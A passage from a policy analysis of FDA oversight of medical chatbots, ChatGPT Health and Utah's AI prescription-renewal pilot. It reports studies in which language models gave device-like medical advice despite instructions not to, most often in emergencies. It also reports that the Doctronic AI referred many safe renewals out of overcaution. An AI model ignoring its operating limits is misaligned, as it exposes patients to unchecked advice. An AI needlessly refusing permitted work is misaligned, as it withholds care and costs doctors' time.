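The first reading fits the statute better. Congress wanted clinicians not to rely primarily on the software, and a doctor who reads the label and works out the dose is relying on the label, regardless of how the model works internally. But the FDA sometimes favors the second reading. It says that clinicians should understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, and it faults the mammography tool for not disclosing the key variables that influenced its recommendations. Deoras's statement that software using a language model "may meet" the criterion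 doesn't settle which reading is correct.

A chatbot for clinicians can therefore probably be non-device CDS when it answers a non-urgent question with a list of options, sources the doctor can open, and a note of what patient information it lacks. This is much harder to say of a whole product that will answer almost any question.

### Models that ignore the limits

One solution would be to instruct the model to stay within the FDA's criteria. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested this with two popular language models in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*. Across a range of scenarios, both models readily gave the kind of decision support that would make software a medical device, despite the instructions. They did so most often in simulated emergencies, according to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions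 About Safety*.

The models are now old, and current ones may follow such instructions better. The FDA has also changed its criteria, so it might now exercise enforcement discretion over some of the single recommendations that counted as device-like in 2024. The result for emergencies is still relevant because the FDA still regulates urgent advice.

The preprint of *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) described the models' output in its abstract as a violation of the FDA's requirements. The published abstract omits that phrase, a sensible change because any legal duties fall on the company, not the model. At the time of publication, the FDA had not authorized any large language model as a decision-support device.

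A company can say that it doesn't intend its chatbot for emergencies, but the FDA may not accept this. In its 2025 letter to Whoop, the FDA considered what customers did, despite the company's disclaimers. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company that knew doctors regularly asked urgent questions would have trouble relying on a disclaimer in its terms of use. Deoras said at the town hall that use in acute care doesn't by itself make software a device, which helps the company a little.

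The company could instead make the chatbot refuse urgent questions, but that might be worse for patients. If a doctor has forgotten the dose of adrenaline for a child in anaphylactic shock, she needs the number immediately. A refusal would keep the product further from the FDA's definition of a device, but she would lose time looking elsewhere. The chatbot also can't reliably tell whether she is treating a child or preparing a lecture.

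### Exam scores and messier tests

*OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenEvidence's Darwin model became the first to score 100% on MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, it had doctors test 6,924 conversations, and they rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to NeuronFeed. These results are very good, but each company was reporting on its own product.

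Boing Boing mentions a harder, unpublished test in which OpenEvidence got fewer than 45 of 100 questions right. The test was in spring, before the Darwin model, and because its questions were deliberately difficult, it is little guide to the error rate on ordinary ones. It does show that a chatbot with a good average can still often be wrong on some kinds of questions, and a doctor can't always tell when she is asking one of them.

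In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) gave seven models 240 cases, first as tidy summaries and then with complications such as irrelevant detail, emotional language or events out of order. On a tidy task about clinical priorities, five of the seven models got 39 of 40 cases right. Models that had performed almost identically on tidy cases differed more once the complications were added.

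In one set of 40 cases, the patient's account contradicted the medical findings. For example, one patient insisted that he didn't drink, although his blood tests pointed to alcohol-related liver damage. GPT-5 abandoned 27% of its correct judgments when given the contradictory version, compared with 6% for DeepSeek. In the liver case, GPT-5 dropped the correct diagnosis. The four largest models did much better at recognizing which problem was most urgent, each reversing only about 5% of its correct answers on that question.

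Extra medical training made one of the smaller models reverse more of its correct judgments in the contradictory cases, 50% compared with 27% before the training. A result from one small model doesn't prove that medical training is harmful in general, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a model is safer because it is called "medical".

These complications probably matter more when a doctor pastes in a long note and asks what to do than when she writes the question herself and can leave out a denial she doesn't believe. She wouldn't see the problem by reading the chatbot's answer, because she sees only one version of that answer.

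Comparisons between products are hard to interpret. Spichak (2026) describes a disputed *Nature Medicine* study in which general-purpose models outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate, an established medical reference. Daniel Nadler, an OpenEvidence co-founder, complained of an "obvious data contamination issue", meaning that models may have seen test questions during training. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. The researchers had released their scoring rubric and some sample questions but not the full set, so outsiders can't easily settle the dispute.

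OpenEvidence (2026) cites a study by researchers at Stanford and Harvard in which doctors chose its product over all other AI chatbots combined. This shows that doctors like the product, but they could like it because it is fast and free.

There is better evidence that OpenEvidence is cautious about emergencies. In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 written cases that an earlier study had used to test ChatGPT Health, a consumer product. ChatGPT Health had underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of the emergencies. OpenEvidence tended to overestimate urgency, which can send people to hospital unnecessarily but is usually the safer mistake.

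### How little of the research is trials

None of these tests measures what happens to patients. Anupam Jena of Harvard, corresponding author on the *JAMA* study, said there is still limited information on "how it's impacting patients". His study didn't measure the accuracy of the answers either. The evidence for sepsis alarms is better in this respect, because researchers have at least compared deaths.

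*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) sorted 11,628 publications on medical uses of language models from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 296 (2.5%) were randomized, controlled or prospective studies, including 84 randomized trials. Of the 835 publications on answering medical questions, nine were randomized, controlled or prospective studies. The researchers used software to sort the publications, so the counts may be a little off, but the proportion would still be small if they had missed half of the trials.

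The trials also tend to study old models. The median randomized trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial's publication. The researchers found that most of this delay comes from the choice of model rather than the time it takes to run a trial. Trials that used a model family still in development were no further behind than other studies. But 62% of the trials used a family that its developer had discontinued, and half didn't specify the exact version they tested.

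If a company has replaced its model since a trial, it can dismiss a bad result as outdated, and a sceptic can dismiss a good one. Old trials may still provide useful evidence about doctors, since people's tendency to trust a confident answer probably changes more slowly than the software does.

Hundreds of thousands of clinicians use OpenEvidence every month, but it has had limited outside scrutiny. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found eleven peer-reviewed evaluations up to January 2026 and described the evidence as heterogeneous.

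### Whether a doctor's review is enough

There is a good case for letting doctors use these chatbots without FDA review. Doctors have long looked things up in textbooks, journals and search engines, and nobody expects the FDA to review textbooks. A chatbot's answer with citations is easier to check than a colleague's informal opinion. The doctor has also examined the patient, knows things the chatbot doesn't and remains responsible for the decision.

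Heavy regulation would also have drawbacks. *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, raises concerns about how the FDA will treat AI tools with advanced analytical abilities. Criterion 4 does disfavor such tools, because a program that finds something in a patient's record that no doctor could have worked out is more likely to be classified as a device than one that repeats a guideline, even if the first program is more accurate.

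The opposing argument is that doctors' review fails when the software is usually right. OpenAI's figure of 99.6% implies one bad answer in every 250 questions. A doctor who asks ten questions a day would get a bad answer about every five weeks. If she took two minutes to open and read the sources for each answer, she would need more than eight hours of checking, on average, to find one. Almost nobody will keep this up. If the chatbot were wrong a fifth of the time, she would find a mistake after about ten minutes of checking and would stay alert.

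A doctor is also least able to check an answer when she most needs help. A cardiologist can judge an answer about heart failure from experience, but the *JAMA* study found that many questions fall outside the doctor's field, where she is less likely to notice a mistake.

However, doctors may still have good reason to use chatbots. Suppose that without help a doctor would get 5% of the same questions wrong, or 50 in 1,000. If she used a chatbot that was wrong 0.4% of the time and accepted every answer without reviewing it, she would get four wrong, and her patients would be much better off.

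That argument depends entirely on the 0.4%, which is the main difficulty with Criterion 4. If doctors review answers carefully, the chatbot's accuracy matters less, and the FDA can reasonably choose not to regulate it. If they mostly trust it, someone needs to check how accurate it is for different drugs, diseases and patients, which the FDA doesn't do for non-device CDS. The exclusion is therefore easiest to justify for the chatbots that doctors don't trust much and don't use.

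A chatbot that misreads a guideline may give thousands of doctors the same wrong dose before anyone notices, whereas a doctor who misremembers a dose affects only her own patients. In response to the January guidance, Goodman and Morgan (2026) argued in *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* that research has to keep up with AI deployment, now that the FDA has relaxed its requirements for many generative tools.

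Hospitals could do some of this research themselves by comparing wards with and without a chatbot, or by checking a random sample of its answers each month. Cedars-Sinai, Mount Sinai and Sutter Health have made OpenEvidence available through their electronic record systems. All three skipped pilot programs, according to PYMNTS's *OpenEvidence Brings Hands-Free Medical AI to 860,000 Clinicians*. Cedars-Sinai said it wanted to give everyone equal access and gather feedback from many specialties. That feedback will leave out any mistakes the doctors don't notice.

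## Chatbots and apps that advise patients

Congress excluded clinical decision-support software from the definition of a medical device only if it advises clinicians. A chatbot may therefore qualify for the exclusion when it answers a doctor's question about a drug, but not when it answers the same question from a patient. The FDA writes in its decision-support guidance that software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". The agency kept this position in January 2026, though many accounts of the new policy omit it.

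That sentence doesn't mean that the FDA has authorized the chatbots people ask about their rashes and blood tests. In July 2026 a spokesperson said that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Companies can still sell these chatbots, partly because they describe them as something other than medical products and partly because the FDA has long left many simpler health apps alone.

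### One program, two users

Suppose a program takes a patient's age, blood pressure and kidney function, lists three suitable drugs and links to the guideline it used. It can meet all four criteria if a pharmacist uses it at work, but if a patient downloads it to manage his own blood pressure, it fails Criterion 3 and the FDA considers it a device.

The difference is justified because the exclusion depends on the user being able to check the advice. The husband may not know that one of the three drugs is risky with the potassium supplements he takes. He can open the guideline, but he won't know which parts matter. A professional licence is only a rough measure of the ability to check advice, since someone who has lived with a rare disease for twenty years may know its literature better than his family doctor.

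The FDA's new policy on single recommendations doesn't help patient software, because it applies only to software that meets all the other criteria, and patient software does not. The agency's examples of regulated software include a program that calculates how much insulin a person with diabetes should take before a meal. Few people would object to regulating that program, since too much insulin can kill. But the FDA's wording is broad enough to cover an app that advises a parent to give a child with diarrhoea more to drink.

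The sentence also leaves out a step in the legal test. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, but software outside that exclusion is a device only if it meets the ordinary definition, which depends on intended use.

The FDA's draft guidance included an explicit policy of enforcement discretion, under which the agency would have left some patient software alone, but it dropped that policy from the 2022 version (Cooley, 2023). In the 2026 version, the FDA says it supports wider access to safe and effective decision support for patients and will add examples to its existing policies as the software evolves.

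### How companies sell them without review

A search engine can return pages about chest pain without FDA clearance because its owner doesn't sell it for diagnosing heart attacks. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can make the same argument. A disclaimer that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment supports that argument, and so does advertising limited to wellness.

If that argument fails, a company can turn to FDA policies that are older than today's chatbots, mainly the *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022). The FDA also publishes 19 examples of software that may legally be a device but that it chooses not to regulate because the risk is low. *Step 7* of the FDA's online questionnaire for developers describes a similar policy for apps that coach people with a chronic disease without suggesting a specific treatment.

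| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Lists possible conditions from a checklist of symptoms and advises when to see a clinician | Leaves it alone |
| Uses a questionnaire to recommend a type of health care facility | Leaves it alone |
| Reports known interactions between a patient's drugs | Leaves it alone |
| Coaches someone with diabetes on diet and exercise | Leaves it alone |
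| Calculates an insulin dose before a meal | Regulates it |
| Monitors signals from a wearable for a heart attack | Regulates it |

The first two rows describe something close to what people want from a chatbot when they feel ill. But the FDA wrote them with checklists and questionnaires in mind, and the only dated addition to its list is from August 2016. A questionnaire with 20 yes-or-no questions has 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, and a computer can check the advice for each one. Nobody can check a chatbot this way, because it accepts any sentence and may answer the same sentence differently the next day.

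The FDA's list doesn't mention chatbots, so it is unclear whether a free conversation counts as a "checklist". If it does, the agency has already agreed to leave much symptom advice alone. Otherwise, companies are relying mostly on the general-purpose argument, which gets weaker with each health feature they add. In August the FDA (2026) asked the public for advice on regulating generative AI devices, so its position may change.

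### The wellness policy and AI

The wellness policy is less clear for chatbot makers than for wristband makers. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the updated guidance "does not specifically address AI-enabled products". Developers and consumers can't always tell whether the policy covers an AI product, such as one that analyses data from a wearable. The briefing also notes that questions remain about generative AI.

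Because the policy judges a product's claims and functions, it arguably doesn't need separate rules for AI in a wristband, where the company writes the on-screen text in advance. But a chatbot writes new text for every user, so its maker can follow all the rules about claims without knowing what the product will tell people.

A company might sell a chatbot for managing stress, which is one of the FDA's accepted wellness purposes. A user then writes that she has hardly left her bed for three weeks and sees no point in anything. The company's claim hasn't changed, but the conversation is now about depression. Suggesting a breathing exercise would keep the chatbot within its stated purpose but might leave her without help she badly needs. If it tells her that she has depression and discusses drugs, it is functioning as a medical device.

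The best reply would probably urge her to get help and give her a crisis line number. It would be perverse for the FDA to object to that, but the wellness guidance doesn't explain how a chatbot should handle such a conversation. The Congressional Research Service reports that when the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI for mental health, participants raised similar questions, asking how to distinguish a wellness product from a low-risk device and from the higher-risk devices the agency focuses on.

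### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, the day after the FDA issued its two guidances. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space inside ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records, Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal so that the chatbot can use this data in its answers. OpenAI suggests asking "How's my cholesterol trending?" or requesting a summary of recent blood tests before an appointment. It says more than 230 million people were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness every week.

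OpenAI also says that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but other parts of the announcement are less consistent with this. More than 260 physicians advised the company, and their work shaped how urgently the chatbot encourages people to see a clinician. Judging urgency is a medical task, although the older policies on symptom checkers may cover it. Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data?* reports that the marketing showed users asking for ways to relieve symptoms.

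*AI in Medicine*, a commentary from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that a company can't escape FDA regulation merely by stating what its product is for. The FDA took the same view of Whoop's disclaimers in 2025, and it could easily find similar evidence about ChatGPT Health.

Suppose a 46-year-old woman has connected her watch and her medical records, and asks why climbing stairs leaves her tired and out of breath. Her latest haemoglobin result is 9.8 grams per decilitre, and the usual lower limit for women is about 12. The reply might include any of these sentences:

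| Sentence in the reply | Type | Likely treatment under FDA policy |
|---|---|---|
| "Going to bed at a regular time may help you feel rested." | Wellness | Not a device function |
| "Haemoglobin carries oxygen in the blood, and low levels can cause tiredness." | General information | Probably not a device function |
| "Your resting heart rate has risen from 62 to 74 since March." | Information about the user | Left alone, as a trend in a vital sign |
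| "Possible causes include anaemia, asthma and heart disease. See a doctor this week." | List of possible conditions | Left alone, if the symptom-checklist policy covers chatbots |
| "Your results show that you have iron-deficiency anaemia." | Diagnosis | Regulated |
| "Take 65 mg of iron every other day." | Treatment | Regulated |

A wristband company in this position could delete the last two sentences from its app. OpenAI has no fixed text to delete, so it has to train or instruct the model not to write those sentences. Weissman and colleagues found that older models often didn't follow such instructions.

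The diagnosis in the table may well be right, and the woman would want to know it. The treatment advice is more dangerous than it looks, because iron deficiency in an adult can come from slow bleeding in the bowel, sometimes caused by cancer. Iron tablets might make her feel better for months while the cause went untreated. A good chatbot would tell her to ask a doctor about bleeding. That reply would be safer, but it would still be medical advice about her own results.

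Chatbots also weaken the FDA's restrictions on what a wristband may display. If a blood pressure reading is in Apple Health, the user can ask a chatbot what it means and get the explanation the band's maker had to leave out. The explanation might be useful, but the chatbot may lack information on how large the band's errors are.

iDrop News' *The Perils of Handing Your Health Data to ChatGPT* describes this kind of mistake. A journalist named Fowler gave ChatGPT Health his Apple Watch data and got back an alarmingly bad grade. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the result "baseless". The chatbot had relied partly on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a person can use during exercise, which Apple has long described as imprecise. This is one man's experience and says little about how often it happens.

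### Emergencies and ordinary users

The most dangerous mistake a health chatbot can make is to reassure someone who needs an ambulance. ChatGPT Health did this in just over half of the emergencies in a set of written cases, which Jia and colleagues later gave to OpenEvidence. A person at home alone may have no other guidance, whereas a doctor who gets the same false reassurance can still examine the patient.

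Even a small error rate would affect many people at this scale. If one in 1,000 of the 230 million weekly users had an emergency, that would be 230,000 people a week, and at the test's error rate the chatbot would underestimate the urgency for almost 119,000 of them. The true figure is probably much lower, because many emergencies are more obvious than a written case, people in severe pain often call for help without asking a chatbot, and newer models may do better. But an error rate of 2% would still affect 4,600 people a week.

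Written cases also leave out the user, who has to describe the problem and understand the answer. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a randomized study by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, included users in the test. Its 1,298 participants read medical scenarios and had to decide what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used any source they liked.

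On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in fewer than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's.

Part of the trouble was that people gave the models incomplete information. Patients don't know which facts matter, so doctors ask follow-up questions, and these models didn't ask them well enough. The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, and its participants were imagining symptoms they didn't have. The gap may be smaller today. Still, the study is a good reason to be wary of safety figures from tests without real users. OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT Health with HealthBench, which grades the model's responses against physician-written criteria, so a response can score well even if the reader misunderstands it.

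People find these chatbots useful. For *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients to keep diaries of their chatbot use for four weeks. The patients used the chatbots to understand medical jargon, communicate with their doctors, weigh decisions and get emotional support. The study explored how people use chatbots, so it can't show whether anyone's health improved. The researchers also told the patients at the start that the tools don't replace professional care, which may have made them more careful than most users.

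The strongest argument for consumer chatbots is access. Many people can't see a doctor this week or can't afford to, so their realistic alternative to a chatbot is often a web search or nothing. The Oxford participants did no better with a chatbot than with their usual sources, but a chatbot that is only as good as a search engine at judging symptoms could still be much better at explaining a blood test. There is little evidence on whether using chatbots makes patients healthier.

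### An AI that renews prescriptions

OpenAI says its chatbot supports a clinician's care. In Utah, a company called Doctronic is testing AI meant to take over one of a clinician's decisions, whether to renew a prescription for a chronic condition. Under Doctronic's agreement with the state, the AI can renew these prescriptions at first with a doctor's approval and later without it. The agreement is dated January 6, 2026 (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026), the same day the FDA issued its guidances.

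A patient goes to a website and confirms their identity. The chatbot asks about their medicines and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to a doctor at Doctronic's telehealth service.

The state can allow this because a 2024 law lets its AI office temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test a product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a term of 12 months. The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It covers about 190 drugs, including some for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression,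 but Doctronic left out all injectable drugs.

The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases of doctor review for prescription renewals issued by AI. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews the renewal soon after the AI issues it. In the third, doctors check only a random sample.

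Accounts differ on how much evidence Utah needs before moving past the first phase. Healthesystems says the phase covers 250 patients, while Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) refers to the first 250 decisions in each class of drug, which would be a far more demanding test.

The medical licensing board learned of the program only after it had started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the program. Alan Smith, a family doctor who heads the board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a bleeding ulcer. He often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months.

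The state refused to suspend the pilot, arguing that it was safe because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. It also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results the state published in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed cases where the first wanted more information, and at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors found 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

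Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewing about 720. The first doctor would approve 655 of those, and neither doctor would approve about 22. The AI would refer the other 280, including about 87 that the doctors would say it could safely have renewed. TechTarget quotes the state's view that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, which seems right. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, says the company can adjust the system to approve more drugs. That would save doctors time but could also lead to more wrong approvals.

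The doctors who reviewed these cases work for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation. According to *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

A more basic problem is that the doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient on a blood thinner had an ulcer last month and the chatbot's record didn't include it, the doctor would miss it too and wrongly agree with the chatbot that the prescription should be renewed. The American College of Physicians argues that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and opposes letting AI approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time.

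Checking the patient's existing medical record would catch some of these cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to that record, and compares the pilot with the information that prescribers across the country usually have when they renew a drug. The comparison is fair, since a busy doctor may approve a refill after a glance at the chart. The changes to the pilot listed in the state's slides include better use of health records and the removal of one drug from the list.

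The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the true rate of serious harm could still be about 1.2% even if none of 250 patients is seriously harmed, and in the first phase a doctor could stop a bad renewal before it reached a patient. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses, though the state thinks its safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

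Later phases will test the software more directly, but they may make errors harder to find. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in the second phase, which is less than the state seems to promise in its letter. Healthesystems reports that this phase will cover 1,000 patients. If each patient made one request and 1% of renewals were wrong, a random check of 100 cases would find no errors about 37% of the time.

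The benefits are uncertain too. Matt Pavelle, another founder, says that not taking medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. If the pilot keeps even a few people from running out of a blood thinner, it could prevent strokes. But in the spring the state had only anecdotes, such as praise for the service's round-the-clock availability and support for several languages. The state plans to measure most outcomes in later phases.

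### Doctor or device

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law. States license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, and Doctronic's executives say their AI belongs to the practice of medicine. Senator Kirk Cullimore, the Utah law's sponsor, summarized the principle as "doctor, not device" in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, thinks AI prescription renewals may count as the practice of medicine, according to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*.

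The argument has some force, because the FDA doesn't regulate a doctor's decision to renew a prescription. But software is still a device when a company gives it more responsibility. The same argument would also exempt software that reads scans, which does a doctor's work too and which the FDA has regulated for years.

Doctronic's legal position also seems to weaken as the pilot advances. In the first phase, the software recommends a renewal to a doctor, who can review the patient's answers and refuse. Doctronic could argue that this is decision support for a clinician, although the plan was always to remove the doctor's approval. By the third phase, no clinician sees most renewals before the patient gets the drug, so the software can't meet Criterion 3 or 4. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that federal law also limits prescribing to licensed professionals, which raises a separate question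 about whether an AI's renewal is valid.

Doctronic's executives would not tell the newspaper whether they had asked the FDA for permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," Oskowitz said. The FDA has not publicly ruled on the program, so patients have the state's safeguards but no federal check on whether the software works.

Utah is expanding the experiment. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October the state also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. The state's slides mention about 40 more proposals. One of the long-term models in the slides would license an AI somewhat like a physician. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training before it began a "digital residency" under state supervision.

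## How the change was made and received

The FDA issued its two guidances as final on the day Makary announced them. Outsiders could object to this much as Utah's medical licensing board did when it complained that it learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started.

### How the FDA normally issues guidance

Companies follow FDA guidance almost as if it were law, so Congress required the agency to have a regulation on how it issues it. That regulation, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), divides guidance into two levels. Level 1 includes first interpretations of a statute, policy changes that are more than minor, and complex or highly controversial subjects. Level 2 covers existing practice and minor changes.

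The FDA normally publishes a draft of Level 1 guidance, invites comments and considers them before writing the final version. It may also hold a public meeting or take the draft to an advisory committee. It can skip these steps if it decides that asking the public first is "not feasible or appropriate".

| Procedure | When the FDA may use it | When the public can influence the text |
|---|---|---|
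| Level 1, normal | Major changes | Before the policy takes effect |
| Level 1, immediate | Major changes, if prior comment is not feasible or appropriate | Afterwards |
| Level 2 | Minor changes and existing practice | Afterwards |

The FDA used the exception during the Covid-19 pandemic. When it later considered issuing more Level 1 guidance this way, the drug industry trade group PhRMA and several other industry groups objected, according to RAPS's *Industry advises FDA not to issue more guidances*. PhRMA said the circumstances had been extraordinary and the exceptions shouldn't become the agency's general practice.

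### What the FDA did in January

It isn't entirely clear which procedure the FDA used on January 6. A table at the end of the reissued decision-support guidance lists "Level 2 guidance procedures" next to the minor correction of January 29, but that label may not cover the much larger January 6 revision. The wellness guidance has no such table.

In *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter infers from the missing comment period that the agency treated both revisions as Level 2. The firm thinks Makary's statements and the size of the changes point to Level 1, and it found no sign that the FDA had decided prior comment was not feasible or appropriate. Gonzalez and Newberger also called the lack of comment unusual for changes that were "more than minor".

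If the changes were minor, the FDA followed its rules in releasing them without a public draft, but Makary's talk of a new era was mostly promotion. If they were as important as he suggested, the agency should have published a draft first. Arnold & Porter mentions both possibilities and doesn't choose between them.

A comment period would probably have improved the documents. Polsinelli's lawyers needed two days to spot the leftover sentence about urgent decisions, and the FDA deleted it on January 29. Someone would surely also have asked what blood pressure range is "appropriate for general wellness use", which wearable makers still have to guess.

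In the FDA's defence, asking for comments doesn't guarantee that the final guidance will resemble the draft. The agency took comments on two drafts of the decision-support guidance before 2022, and the CDS Coalition then petitioned it to rescind the final version because that version departed so far from the draft, according to Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things*. Developers had less say in the 2026 text, but many of them preferred it.

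The FDA keeps a public docket open for each guidance, so anyone can still comment. But the agency warns that it may not act on comments until it next revises the document. Before January 2026, it had gone more than six years without revising the wellness guidance and more than three without revising the decision-support guidance.

### How easily someone could undo it

A later commissioner could reverse the policy as quickly as Makary introduced it. On January 17, 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended, the FDA denied a petition from the CDS Coalition, which had argued that the agency's 2022 rule against single recommendations held back innovation. The FDA defended the rule, saying that "innovation is meaningless if there is no assurance" that the devices are safe and effective, according to Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025). Less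 than a year later, it stopped enforcing the rule in many of the cases that developers cared about.

The FDA eased oversight without changing its reading of the statute, as Covington points out, so a future commissioner who wanted to regulate heart-risk calculators again wouldn't need a new legal theory.

Until then, companies have some protection from individual FDA reviewers who disagree with the policy. The regulation lets FDA employees depart from guidance only with a good reason and a supervisor's agreement. *Comment from Public Member Erika Lietzan* (2020) says that FDA lawyers use this rule to force a review of decisions that depart from guidance, and that staff take it seriously.

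Opponents could also challenge the change in court. Arnold & Porter and Health Law Advisor both suggest that they might cite the missing comment period, and Arnold & Porter names the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Such a lawsuit would be hard to win. Courts rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, a principle the Supreme Court set out in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), an FDA case. Congress also wrote into section 520(o) that nothing in it limits the agency's authority to "exercise enforcement discretion as to any device".

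But a broad policy is easier to challenge in court than a decision about one product. Paediatricians and health groups sued over FDA guidance that had let e-cigarettes stay on the market for years without the review Congress required, and in 2019 a federal judge in Maryland struck it down. A company that had paid for clearance of its own blood pressure band might have a better claim against the January guidances, because it could say that uncleared rivals were taking its customers. Even if the company won on procedure, the FDA could take comments for a few months and issue the same text again.

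A developer might sue for the opposite reason, to establish that software giving one recommendation isn't a device. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, even if the agency's reading is reasonable. If the developer won, a later commissioner couldn't bring such software back under the device rules just by withdrawing the policy.

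Another petition that the FDA denied in January 2025 went further, claiming that the 2022 guidance violated the First Amendment by restricting doctors' professional speech. The FDA argued on various grounds that software outputs are not protected speech, and said its policy would be constitutional even if they were. If a court disagreed, the ruling could affect much more than risk scores, because a sepsis alarm also conveys information to a doctor.

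### How big the change was

Lawyers disagreed within days about how much the FDA had changed its oversight. Sheppard Mullin described "a significant shift" in how the FDA regulates digital health in *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Honigman wrote in *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* that the documents were not "wholesale revisions". Cooley called the decision-support changes incremental, and Covington thought the new text did not represent "a fundamental deregulatory shift".

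Some of the excitement came from misreading the FDA's guidance. The agency moved its concerns about automation and urgency to Criterion 4, but Sheppard Mullin wrote that it had walked them back and so expanded what clinicians could use without device regulation. The FDA also lists finger-prick glucose meters, which require piercing the skin, among the products that are not general wellness products. The firm described them as non-invasive and able to escape regulation.

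The people who saw a small change for decision-support software are mostly right. Congress set the four criteria. The FDA still regulates software that analyses images, gives urgent advice or serves patients, and the guidance ends with 32 examples of software the agency intends to oversee. The main addition is the policy on single recommendations, with about two pages of examples, which matters a lot to a company selling a risk score but not to one selling a stroke detector.

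The wellness guidance also keeps most of its old text, including the definition of a wellness product, the two kinds of claim and the three questions about risk. The eleven-page document adds roughly a page on non-invasive sensing and three examples of wearables. But under the new text, companies can sell blood pressure estimates of the kind that the FDA had called illegal six months earlier. Gonzalez and Newberger described the change as a pendulum swing and expected many more products to reach the market without review.

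The two camps were partly discussing different documents. Covington's remark concerned decision support. Its separate note on the wellness policy, *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), said the revision might advance innovation for some wearables but also introduce new questions and ambiguities.

Thomas Kingsley, a doctor, thought even the wellness change was mostly "a formal alignment" with how the FDA already handled these products (Pratt, 2026, *FDA signals softer stance on health devices*). That is true of heart rate, which Apple, Garmin and Google had long shown on their watches without review, but not of blood pressure, since the FDA had sent Whoop a warning letter about its blood pressure feature.

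### Who welcomed it and who objected

Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation" and "promote innovation to keep America first". Sheppard Mullin reports that he also said at CES that FDA regulation had to move "at Silicon Valley speed". The firm saw the change as good for investors, since clearer boundaries make it easier to check whether a company they might buy is selling an illegal device.

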